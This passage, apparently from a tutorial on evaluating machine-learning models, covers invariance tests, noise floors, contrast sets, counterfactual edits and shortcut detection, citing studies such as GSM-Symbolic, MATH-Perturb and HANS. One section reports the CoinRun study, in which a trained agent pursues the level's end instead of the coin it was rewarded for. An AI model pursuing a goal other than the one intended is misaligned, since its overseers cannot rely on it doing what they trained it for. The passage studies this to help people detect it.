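Ordinary datasets don't contain these pairs, because the photographer photographed a given duck over water or over land, but not both. Veitch and colleagues worked out what pattern an invariant model would produce in ordinary data. The pattern depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

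In the bird photos, the label causes the input, since the kind of bird in front of the camera affects how the photo looks. Suppose there are equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, each against its usual background 95% of the time, and a model uses only the bird and errs on 5% of photos whatever the background. This model is invariant to the background, but it answers "waterbird" for 90.5% of the photos with water and only 9.5% of those with land, because most birds over water are waterbirds. The association disappears within each label. Among actual waterbirds, for example, the model answers "waterbird" 95% of the time over both water and land. Formally, the model's output f(X) is independent of the background Z given the label Y.

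The pattern is different for a model that predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful. Here the input causes the label, because readers vote after reading the text. Suppose a review's sentiment should not matter but correlates with the votes because both vary with the type of product. In an extreme case, every book review is positive, every clothing review is negative, and half of the reviews in each group are detailed. Readers vote all the book reviews helpful, but only the detailed clothing reviews.

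A model that goes by detail alone predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so its output is independent of sentiment overall. Among the reviews that readers did find helpful, however, it predicts "helpful" for half of the positive ones and all of the negative ones. An invariant model therefore shows no association overall but does show one within a label, which is the reverse of what happens with the birds. (If the correlation comes from how someone selected the data, and not from a common cause such as product type, the pattern can be the same as for the birds.)

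This matters when developers try to train a model to be invariant, because they can penalize departures from the expected pattern only if they know which pattern to expect. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT classifiers to tell from a review whether the product was clothing, regardless of the review's sentiment. In this task the label causes the input, since the type of product influences the text. Penalizing the association between predictions and sentiment within each label made the classifiers less sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives, while penalizing the overall association made them more sensitive.

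Even the right pattern doesn't prove that a model is invariant, because it describes only proportions. Changes in individual answers can cancel out, as they can in average accuracy, and detecting them requires actual pairs of inputs.

Invariance does give a guarantee for one kind of distribution shift, in which the non-causal link between the label and Z can change but the causal relationships and the share of each label stay the same. When the label causes the input, the invariant model with the lowest risk on the training data also has the lowest risk of any invariant model on the new data. For example, suppose each kind of bird appears against its usual background only 20% of the time in deployment. The bird-only model keeps its 95% accuracy, while a rule that uses only the background falls from 95% to 20%.

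When the input causes the label, the guarantee needs more assumptions. One is that, apart from the non-causal link, the part of the input that Z doesn't affect contains everything useful for predicting the label. In an experiment with helpfulness votes, Veitch and colleagues varied the correlation between sentiment and votes from negative to positive. An ordinary classifier did worse than chance at the far end of that range. Classifiers with the appropriate penalty did better on the shifted data but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

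The guarantee also applies only among invariant models, and a model that isn't invariant may be better than any of them. For instance, enthusiastic reviewers might write longer reviews, and readers everywhere might find longer reviews more helpful. A model that is invariant to sentiment can't use the extra length that enthusiasm produces, even though that length would help it predict helpfulness on every dataset.

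### Subtracting the noise floor

The formal condition assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input. Large language models often don't, because they usually choose each token at random according to its probability. Testers can reduce this variation by using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, but some commercial models don't offer that option. Without it, some answers will change even when the tester reruns the same prompt, and the rate at which they change is called the noise floor.

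Suppose that rerunning a prompt changes 6% of answers and rewording it changes 9%. Only the difference of 3 percentage points is evidence that the rewording had an effect. Reporting the full 9% would overstate the effect threefold.

The excess is itself an estimate, so it needs a confidence interval. The tester can make the interval narrower by pairing the trials, which means measuring both rates on the same questions. For each of 1,000 questions, the tester runs the original prompt twice and the reworded prompt once. The first run of the original serves as the reference for the other two. The results might look like this:

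| | Rewording changes the answer | Rewording does not |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning changes the answer | 40 | 20 |
| Rerunning does not | 50 | 890 |

Rewording changed 90 answers and rerunning changed 60, as in the example. The 40 questions that changed both times cancel out, so the excess is (50 − 20)/1,000, or 3 points. Its standard error is

√((0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03²)/1,000) ≈ 0.0083

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 1.4 to 4.6 points. If the tester had measured the two rates on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the interval would have been 0.7 to 5.3. With only 200 paired questions and the same proportions, it would be −0.6 to 6.6, and the tester couldn't rule out that the rewording had no effect.

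Subtraction can also miss a real effect. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 50% of the time, and rewording the question raises that to 90%. Two runs of the original prompt disagree 50% of the time, and so do a run of the original and a run of the reworded version (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9). The excess is zero, although the rewording changed the model's behavior a great deal. To detect this change, the tester has to run each version several times and compare how often each answer comes up.

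### Reordered answer options

One simple edit to a multiple-choice question is to reorder its options. The tester then compares the content of the model's choices, not their letters, because the right answer may have moved from B to D. Options such as "all of the above" or "both A and B" need care because they can stop making sense when the order changes.

An ordinary accuracy score can hide a reliance on position. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly wherever the right option appears, and picks option A for the rest. If the right answer is equally likely to be in any of four positions, the model scores 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 85%. Shuffling the options again gives about the same score, even though option A now contains a different answer for most of the guessed questions. The tester can expose the reliance on position by putting the right answer in the same place every time.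 The model then scores 100% when the right answer is always at A, and 80% when it is always at B, C or D.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a related test on models that decide whether two questions are duplicates. The order of the questions should not matter, because if one duplicates the other, the reverse is also true. Swapping the order changed the prediction in 4.4% of cases for BERT and 2.2% for RoBERTa, a similar model. These rates are low, but the models were failing a basic requirement of a task on which they had scored above human accuracy in benchmarks.

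### Changed names, changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

The best-known test of this kind for mathematical reasoning is *GSM-Symbolic*, which is based on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) suspected that some language models had seen the GSM8K questions in training and were matching patterns from memory. They turned 100 of the questions into templates with slots for names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways, checked ten samples from each by hand, and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models.

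Changing a name in a problem doesn't change the right answer, and changing a number usually changes the answer but not the steps that lead to it. A model's accuracy should therefore stay the same after either change. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that most models stayed close to their original scores when only the names changed. Changing the numbers lowered the scores further and made them more variable. Across the 50 versions of the full test, the best and worst scores of one model, Gemma2-9B, were more than 12 points apart.

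Another variant, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and the much smaller Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

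The table gives accuracy on the 100 original questions and on the two kinds of variant.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
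| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as evidence that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The evidence from new names and numbers is weaker than they suggest, because their significance test treated the score on the original questions as exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that the test should allow for sampling error in both datasets being compared. Phi-3-mini's score of 85 out of 100 on the original questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 92%, which includes its 80.7% on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their differences are not significant under these assumptions.

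Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the open models. Their analysis accounts for differences in difficulty between templates, so it in effect compares each original question with its own variants. To calculate confidence intervals, they repeatedly drew whole templates at random, keeping all versions of a question together, because 50 variants of one question provide much less evidence than 50 unrelated questions. Accuracy changed significantly in only 8 of the 20 models.

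That doesn't show that the other 12 were unaffected, since a drop of a few points can easily fall short of significance with 100 templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that 21 of their 25 models did better on the originals than was typical on the variants, but this is only weak support for them because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than their variants, we would expect most models to do worse on the variants.

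The originals may have been easier. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contain larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. After they corrected for the size of the numbers, the change in accuracy was no longer significant in four of the eight models. One of the eight, Phi-2, also stopped doing significantly worse on the variants when it could write code for a computer to run, which suggests that it had trouble with the arithmetic. For two others, Gemma2-9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data.

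Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic mistakes should not count as failures of reasoning, but the line between the two isn't always clear. They themselves cite GSM-Ranges, a 2025 benchmark with much larger numbers, where the large numbers often led models to make reasoning errors as well.

None of this explains the results with irrelevant clauses, which Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine. A drop from 80.7% to 18.0% is far too big to be sampling error. A more serious worry is that some of the clauses may be relevant. One question asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably think the question is about what is left. The kiwi question is much less ambiguous. So is a question that mentions last year's lower prices while asking what someone should pay now,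 which o1-preview got wrong by using last year's prices.

All these scores come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how models of 2026 would perform. GPT-4o already lost almost nothing when the names and numbers changed, so this part of the test has little room left to expose faults in stronger models. The irrelevant clauses left more room, but o1-preview did much better on them than any other model. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong writer set out to re-test the original claims on frontier models of 2026 because they had seen no follow-up work explicitly showing that the failures were gone.

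### Scanners, brightness and contrast

Testers of image models have traditionally changed properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness. These edits are easy to make, and moderate ones don't affect the diagnosis in an X-ray. But they may not resemble the changes a model encounters in deployment, such as a hospital's switch to a new scanner. Developers also often apply similar edits to the training images, so a model can become robust to them without becoming robust to anything else.

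Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, compared these simple edits with more realistic ones. They trained a generative model to change a chest X-ray so that it looks as if it came from a different scanner or a patient of the other recorded sex. The model is meant to keep the rest of the patient's anatomy the same.

They then trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from only one scanner manufacturer or only one sex. They measured how each classifier's score changed on the simple edits, on the generated images, and on real X-rays from the group missing from its training data. They matched the real X-rays to the originals for age and the share of patients with pneumonia. A useful edit should change the scores the same way the real images do.

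The generated images were much better predictors. For scanners, the correlation between the predicted and real changes was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best of the simple edits. For recorded sex, it was 0.85, compared with about 0.47. The classifiers scored higher on real images from one of the two scanner manufacturers than on images like their training data. Only the generated images predicted this improvement.

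The correlation of 0.93 probably makes the method look more precise than it is. It combines classifiers tested in both directions between the two manufacturers, and the real scores rose in one direction and fell in the other. A test that only distinguishes the two directions can therefore get a high correlation. Kendall's tau, which measures only how well the predictions rank the classifiers, was 0.49, but still well above the 0.13 of the best simple edit.

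The method also worked on mammograms, but less well. The correlation was 0.69, and the generated images matched the direction of the change in 96% of cases but underestimated its size. For one of the three scanners, all the simple edits were slightly closer to the real change, which was small.

Stammel and colleagues needed images from the new scanner to build the generator, but not diagnoses for those images. The method therefore reduces the need for labeled data but can't test a scanner that nobody has images from. They also warn that changing the recorded sex may change other things that correlate with it, such as how staff took the X-ray. If a classifier does worse on the edited images, one of these other changes may be the cause rather than the patient's sex.

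### Interpreting failures and passes

When an edit changes more answers than the noise floor can explain, the model may be relying on what the tester changed, or its answers may be so unstable that almost any edit would change some of them.

The direction of the changes can help show whether a model relies on the name or is just unstable. If replacing one name with another makes ratings more negative nearly every time, the model probably relies on the name. If about as many ratings go up as down, instability is more likely. The BERT sentiment model that Ribeiro and colleagues tested changed its predictions in a consistent direction. In simple sentences like "I am a black woman", it always predicted negative sentiment when the group was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, and positive sentiment when it was Asian or straight.

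Comparing different edits also helps in interpreting the failure rates. Google's service failed 20.8% of the time when the location changed and 10.2% of the time when two letters changed places, so perhaps half of the location failures had little to do with the location. Amazon's 24.8% failure rate with random links stands out more, since its rates for the other edits were between 9% and 15%. These comparisons are rough because some edits alter the text more than others.

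A pass is harder to interpret. If a tester makes 100 edits and none changes the answer, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 100 independent trials about 5% of the time. The result also applies only to the kind of edit the tester tried.

A model can also be too invariant. A classifier that labels every photo "waterbird", for example, passes every invariance test. Training for invariance can accidentally produce such a model. On a task of classifying how pairs of sentences relate, Veitch and colleagues' model gave the same answer to every input when they made the invariance penalty too strong.

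Partial cases are harder to notice. Of the three commercial services, Microsoft's was the least affected by changes to people's names, with a failure rate of 2.4%. Yet it failed on every test sentence with a negation at the end. If a model overlooks the words "but it wasn't", adding them doesn't change its answer, even though they reverse the meaning. To find this kind of fault, the tester has to make edits that should change the answer.

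## Counterfactual interventions: changing what should matter

A counterfactual intervention changes the part of an input that should determine the answer, for example by replacing the woodpecker in a forest photo with a duck of about the same size. Because the forest hasn't changed, a model that relies on the background keeps its old answer and gets the edited photo wrong.

If the new birds are as clear as the old ones, the drop in accuracy from the original photos to the edited ones also shows how much a model relies on the background. The accuracy of the rule that uses the background only when the bird is unclear would fall from 100% on photos with the usual backgrounds to 60% on the edited photos.

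### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to ten language datasets. A contrast set is a test example and a few slightly altered versions, most of which have a different right answer. For instance, in a task about whether a sentence describes a pair of photos, changing "two dogs" to "three dogs" makes a true sentence false.

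Researchers who knew the datasets well, and in most cases had built them, produced nearly 5,900 edited examples. Most edits took one to three minutes, though those for a grammar task took about 15. Gardner and colleagues advise editors not to look at a model's answers while they work, because the edits would then target that model's quirks.

The table shows six of the ten tasks. The scores are accuracies, except that the passage questions involving arithmetic use F1 in the two middle columns.

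| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a movie review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Does a sentence describe two photos? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Passage questions involving arithmetic | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

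The edited examples might have been harder. To check, the researchers took four of the tests themselves, avoiding examples they had written. On movie reviews, their accuracy fell by 0.4 points and the model's by 9.6, so difficulty explains almost none of the model's decline. On a task about what pronouns and other phrases refer to, their accuracy fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so difficulty may explain a substantial part of its decline.

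These models were among the best of their time, but most were built on BERT or its contemporaries, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Pair consistency

The last column of the table gives the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original. When each set contains one original and one edit, this share is the pair consistency.

Pair consistency can't be worked out from the two accuracy scores. If a model gets a share a of the originals right and a share b of the edits, its consistency c can lie anywhere in this range:

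a + b − 1 ≤ c ≤ min(a, b)

A model that gets 90% of the originals and 80% of the edits right will get both right in between 70% and 80% of pairs, depending on how often its errors fall in the same pairs.

| Out of 100 pairs | Errors in different pairs | Errors overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 80 |
| Only the original right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the edit right | 10 | 0 |
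| Both wrong | 0 | 10 |

When a task has two labels and every edit reverses the correct one, a model that gets exactly one member of a pair right has given both the same label. Suppose a model makes 10 errors on either the original or the edited examples and 20 on the other set. It gives both members the same label in 30 pairs if the errors all fall in different pairs, but in only 10 if they overlap as much as possible. Two models with identical accuracies on both sets can therefore differ threefold in how often their answer stays the same after the edit.

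The movie-review model's consistency of 77.8% is almost exactly the lowest possible given its accuracies, so it must have given both reviews the same label in nearly all the pairs it failed.

The grammar result shows the same pattern more strongly. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The program got both the original and the edit right in 17.3% of pairs, compared with the roughly 30% (0.647 × 0.460) expected if its successes on the two were unrelated. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it had a fixed bias towards one of the two words and hardly ever changed its answer to suit the rest of the phrase.

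Consistency scores are comparable only between sets of the same size. A model that is right on 90% of items, with independent errors, gets every item right in 81% of pairs but only 53% of sets of six.

### Edits by crowd workers

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise movie reviews so that the opposite rating applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The final data contain edits by 518 people, including revised versions of 2,440 reviews.

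Each revised review has the opposite label but keeps most of the original's incidental words, which makes the revisions useful for training as well as testing. A simple linear model trained on the original reviews associated "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. Workers had no reason to edit such words, so in the combined data these words appear with both labels and stop being useful cues.

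The table compares this linear model with BERT. Each row for originals or revisions uses about 1,700 training reviews, and the combined rows use twice as many.

| Model and training data | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, originals | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Linear model, revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| Linear model, both | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| BERT, originals | 87.4% | 82.2% |
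| BERT, revisions | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| BERT, both | 88.5% | 95.1% |

Training on both kinds of review slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on the originals. When trained on the same number of reviews, all of them originals, BERT scored 90.2% on the originals, 1.7 points higher than when trained on both kinds. It scored 86.1% on the revisions, 9 points lower.

The revised reviews also have their own peculiarities. A model trained on them did very well on other revisions but poorly on originals, perhaps because the workers who wrote them relied on obvious words such as "great" and "bad". BERT also distinguished revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Part of the drop in accuracy when models trained on originals are tested on revisions may therefore come from the difference in style.

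Cleaner evidence comes from a task in which a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Kaushik and colleagues trained a model on the hypotheses alone, and it still got 69.0% of the original pairs right, so the hypotheses contained a strong cue to the answer. When workers rewrote only the premises to change the right answer, the model's accuracy fell to 15.4%, well below the 34.6% it would have scored by always choosing the most common label. Because the model received only the hypotheses, it gave the same answers as before, and every answer that had been right was now wrong.

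BERT received both sentences as input but showed a similar weakness after training on about 1,700 original pairs. Its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 39.7% when the premises were changed.

### Changing the rule

A tester can also keep the question and change the rule for answering it. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, describe a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the question and w is the set of background assumptions. They vary w, whereas ordinary tests vary x. Their tests include addition in unusual number bases, a version of Python that counts list positions from one, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped.

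For example, 35 + 47 is 82 in base 10. In base 9, the digit to the left of the units counts nines instead of tens. Adding 5 and 7 gives twelve, which is one nine and three units, so the last digit is 3 and the carry is 1. The answer is therefore 83. A model that has learned only the base-10 routine will answer 82.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other 2023 models on 11 tasks, under both the usual rules and altered ones. Changing the rules consistently lowered performance, in some cases from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models still did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, and models that did well under the usual rules generally did well under the new ones. This suggests that the models relied on both general skill and habits tied to the familiar version of each task.

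A model could fail because it didn't understand the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a simple comprehension check to each task, such as asking which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed, so its failures on the full tasks are more informative than those of models that often failed the check.

Difficulty is harder to rule out. Base 11 requires an extra digit, and a musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in a new key may recall it in the familiar key and then convert it, which adds a step. But all four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Familiarity explains this more naturally than difficulty does, since adding in base 9 is hardly more difficult than adding in base 8.

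### When the old method stops working

Changing the numbers in *GSM-Symbolic* did not change the method needed to solve the problems. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes edits that make the original method fail. Twelve PhD students took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and wrote two variants of each. One variant has a different answer but can be solved in the same way, and the other needs a different method. Both stay close to the original wording.

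| Model | Originals | Same method works | Old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The three top-scoring models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They did almost as well as before when the same method still worked, and lost less accuracy than the other models when it didn't. Between the two variants, o1-mini's accuracy fell by about a sixth and GPT-4o's by more than a third. The 18 models tested all date from early 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how much of the weakness remains in the reasoning models of 2026.

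The drops alone also can't measure reliance on old methods, because the variants that defeat those methods are harder. The annotators often made the mathematics more complex on purpose, for instance by raising the degree of a polynomial. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes this added complexity.

The wrong answers give more direct evidence. One original problem seats ten people at a round table, chooses three at random, and asks for the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the edited version, the three people present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both of the others. Only two of the six orders in which three people can fill consecutive seats put the second presenter in the middle, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

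After reading 20 wrong answers, Huang and colleagues attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to misusing a familiar method in this way. With a sample of 20, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Most models gave the original problem's answer in fewer than 10% of their errors, but three of the four that scored highest on the harder variants did so in 10% or more. Counting these repeated answers misses some cases, because applying the old method to new numbers can produce a new wrong answer.

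Huang and colleagues also showed models the original problem and its solution before giving them the edited one. For the large commercial models, this corrected 24% to 40% of the earlier errors on the harder variants but introduced nearly as many new ones. They interpret the new errors as a sign that the old solution misled the models. Some of these changes would probably have occurred anyway, since Claude got the round-table problem right in only half of 20 repeated trials.

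### Acting on an unstated constraint

More recent models have trouble with a much simpler kind of question. In February 2026, people on social media shared the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which is usually sensible for such a short distance, but the car has to be at the car wash.

A model that answers "drive" may have taken into account that the car must be at the car wash, or it may recommend driving whatever the errand. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these possibilities by removing the constraint. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is the better choice.

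They built 100 such pairs, typically by changing a word or two, such as "couch" to "lamp" in a question about moving furniture. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if the edit reversed the action that the raters preferred. The main score is selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model chooses the action the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and p_R is how often it chooses that action after the edit removes the constraint. A model that always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0.

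| Model | Constraint applies (p_A) | Constraint removed (p_R) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models tested, in their July 2026 versions, applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth on selectivity, but would have come first if the models had been ranked only on questions where the constraint applies. The human figure is probably too high, because the ratings behind it were also used to choose which pairs to keep.

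The models still make the original mistake. When something has to be physically present, as the car does, they chose the right action only 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for the other kinds of constraint. They chose driving 46% of the time on average when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car.

To see how distance and the constraint combine, Li and colleagues also measured how strongly seven open-weight models favored walking to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. In all seven, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the constraint only lowered it by a roughly constant amount. A model that treated the constraint as decisive would favor driving to the car wash at every distance. GPT-OSS-120B did choose driving to a car wash 100 meters away, but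 mainly because its preference for walking was already weak.

Testing on pairs can also change whether a fix appears to work. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its score on a separate set of 500 questions, most not in carefully matched pairs. On the 100 pairs, the same instruction left p_A almost unchanged and raised p_R by about 5 points, which made the model slightly less selective.

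### Moving the coin

The same approach can show what an agent pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so running to the end earned as much reward as looking for the coin.

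The researchers then moved the coin and left the rest of the game as it was. An agent that pursued the coin would change its route. The trained agent often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles on the way, so the unfamiliar layout probably had not simply made it play badly.

If the moved coin lies on the path to the end of the level, an agent that ignores coins will still pick it up by accident, so only levels where the routes to the coin and to the end differ are informative. To find out whether the agent seeks the end wall or just keeps going right, the tester would have to move the wall as well.

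### When an edit is valid

These inferences depend on the edit changing only what the tester intended. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes how to check this but doesn't test any models. Before looking at the results, the tester should state which property the edit changes, which properties it preserves, and how the model should respond. The edit should be as small as possible, and the model should have the same computing budget for both versions.

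An edit is hard to interpret when it changes more than the feature being tested. Suppose a puzzle depends on whether one object is above or beside another, and the tester changes this relation but also adds objects and alters the layout. If the model's answer changes, any of these edits could be the reason. If the model gets the new puzzle wrong, the extra objects may have made the puzzle harder.

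Kim and Kim recommend matched controls, which apply the same manipulation where it shouldn't affect the answer. For the bird photos, the tester can paste a different woodpecker into the forest. If the model handles the new woodpecker but not the duck, the pasting is probably not the problem. If it fails on both, the failure may be a test artefact.

The *MATH-Perturb* variants that keep the original method control for rewording, but not for the harder mathematics in the variants that need a new method. To control for difficulty, a tester could add unfamiliar problems that need the new method and are as hard for people as the edited ones. If a model solves these more often than the edited versions of familiar problems, the familiar wording is probably leading it towards the old method.

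With agents, the tester also has to distinguish a response to new evidence from continued trial and error. Kim and Kim suggest starting several runs from the same point in a game. In one run, the agent receives evidence against its current hypothesis. In the others, it receives supporting evidence, irrelevant evidence or none. If the agent revises its hypothesis only in the run with contrary evidence, it is probably responding to that evidence. If it does so about equally often in all the runs, it may just be trying things until something works.

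### Interpreting an unchanged answer

If a model keeps its old answer after a valid edit, something other than the edited feature probably determines the answer, but the test doesn't show what. A model that still labels the photo "landbird" after a duck replaces the woodpecker may be using the forest, or it may call every photo "landbird" or fail to recognize ducks of that size. Showing it the same duck over water helps only partly. If it still answers "landbird", the forest isn't needed to explain the error. If it answers "waterbird", it might be recognizing the duck or using the water.

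Random variation can also make a model seem to ignore an edit, so repeated runs matter as much here as in invariance tests. If a model gives the old answer once on the edited input, only further runs can show whether it does so in 5 of 10 runs or in all 10.

Errors in grading can produce the same pattern. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to their paired questions. When the grading instructions described the constraint from the original version, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited questions as wrong. When the instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, its grades matched the true result in all 480 cases. A tester who used the original instructions for both versions would have concluded that the models almost never responded to the edit.

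## Counterfactual interventions on a suspected shortcut

When a model keeps its old answer after an edit to the bird, the tester has to find out what the model relied on instead. One way is to intervene on a suspected cue, such as the background. The tester can make the cue conflict with the evidence, remove the evidence, add or delete the cue, or reverse the link between the cue and the label across the whole test set. Removing the evidence is often the easiest of these tests to run and to overinterpret.

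### Setting the cue against the evidence

In a conflict test, the cue and the intended feature point to different answers, and the tester counts how often the model follows each. The best-known example comes from *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2019), by Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues. They used software to repaint one picture with the surface of another, making images such as a cat with elephant skin. People went by the shape in about 96% of cases. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet (a collection of photos in 1,000 categories), did so in about 22%.

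Those percentages leave out every answer that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose a model calls 10 of 100 such images cats and 30 elephants, and gives an unrelated answer for the other 60. Its shape score is 10/40, or 25%, although it recognized neither animal in most of the images. The score also measures preference rather than correctness. Elephant skin is evidence of an elephant, so a low score is a sign of a shortcut only if the designer wanted the model to rely on shape.

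The same researchers raised ResNet-50's score to about 81% by training it on photos repainted in the styles of random paintings. In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues reported 87% for ViT-22B, an image model with 22 billion parameters.

Later models look worse on a different test. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, measured how much accuracy models lost on ImageNet photos repainted in random styles. One of the strongest models, pretrained on 3.6 billion images, scored 88% on ordinary photos and about 25% on repainted ones, compared with 76% and 7% for a ResNet-50. The repainted photos don't contain a second category for the model to choose, so the loss isn't a conflict score. Some of the loss may occur because the repainting damages the shapes. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

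Conflict tests also work on text. A model that has to decide whether a premise supports a hypothesis may rely on the two sentences sharing most of their words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set called HANS, in which each premise contains all the words of its hypothesis. The hypothesis follows from the premise in only half of the pairs. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". BERT scored about 84% on an ordinary test. On HANS, it got nearly all the pairs right when the hypothesis followed from the premise, but far fewer than half when it didn't.

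The entailed and non-entailed pairs in HANS need separate scores, because a model that always goes by word overlap and a model that guesses at random both get about 50% overall. The first gets every entailed pair right and every non-entailed pair wrong, while the second gets about half of each group right.

In a follow-up, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy on the ordinary test stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on sentences like the doctor and lawyer pair it ranged from 0% to 66%. By the reasoning of D'Amour and colleagues, this points to underspecification, since some copies relied on the cue much less than others but did about as well on the ordinary test. These scores don't describe the language models of 2026, which are far more capable than BERT.

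### Removing the evidence

A tester can also withhold the evidence that should determine the answer and measure how much the score drops. Examples include the X-ray classifier that received only file properties and the model that received only the hypotheses. If the score stays well above chance, something in the rest of the input predicts the answer.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) tested leading models on medical questions that come with an image. The models often answered correctly even without the image.

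For multiple-choice questions, the tester can hide the question and show only the options. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, argue that a model that answers correctly this way isn't always using a shortcut. In one of their examples, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three don't break down, and answer that question.

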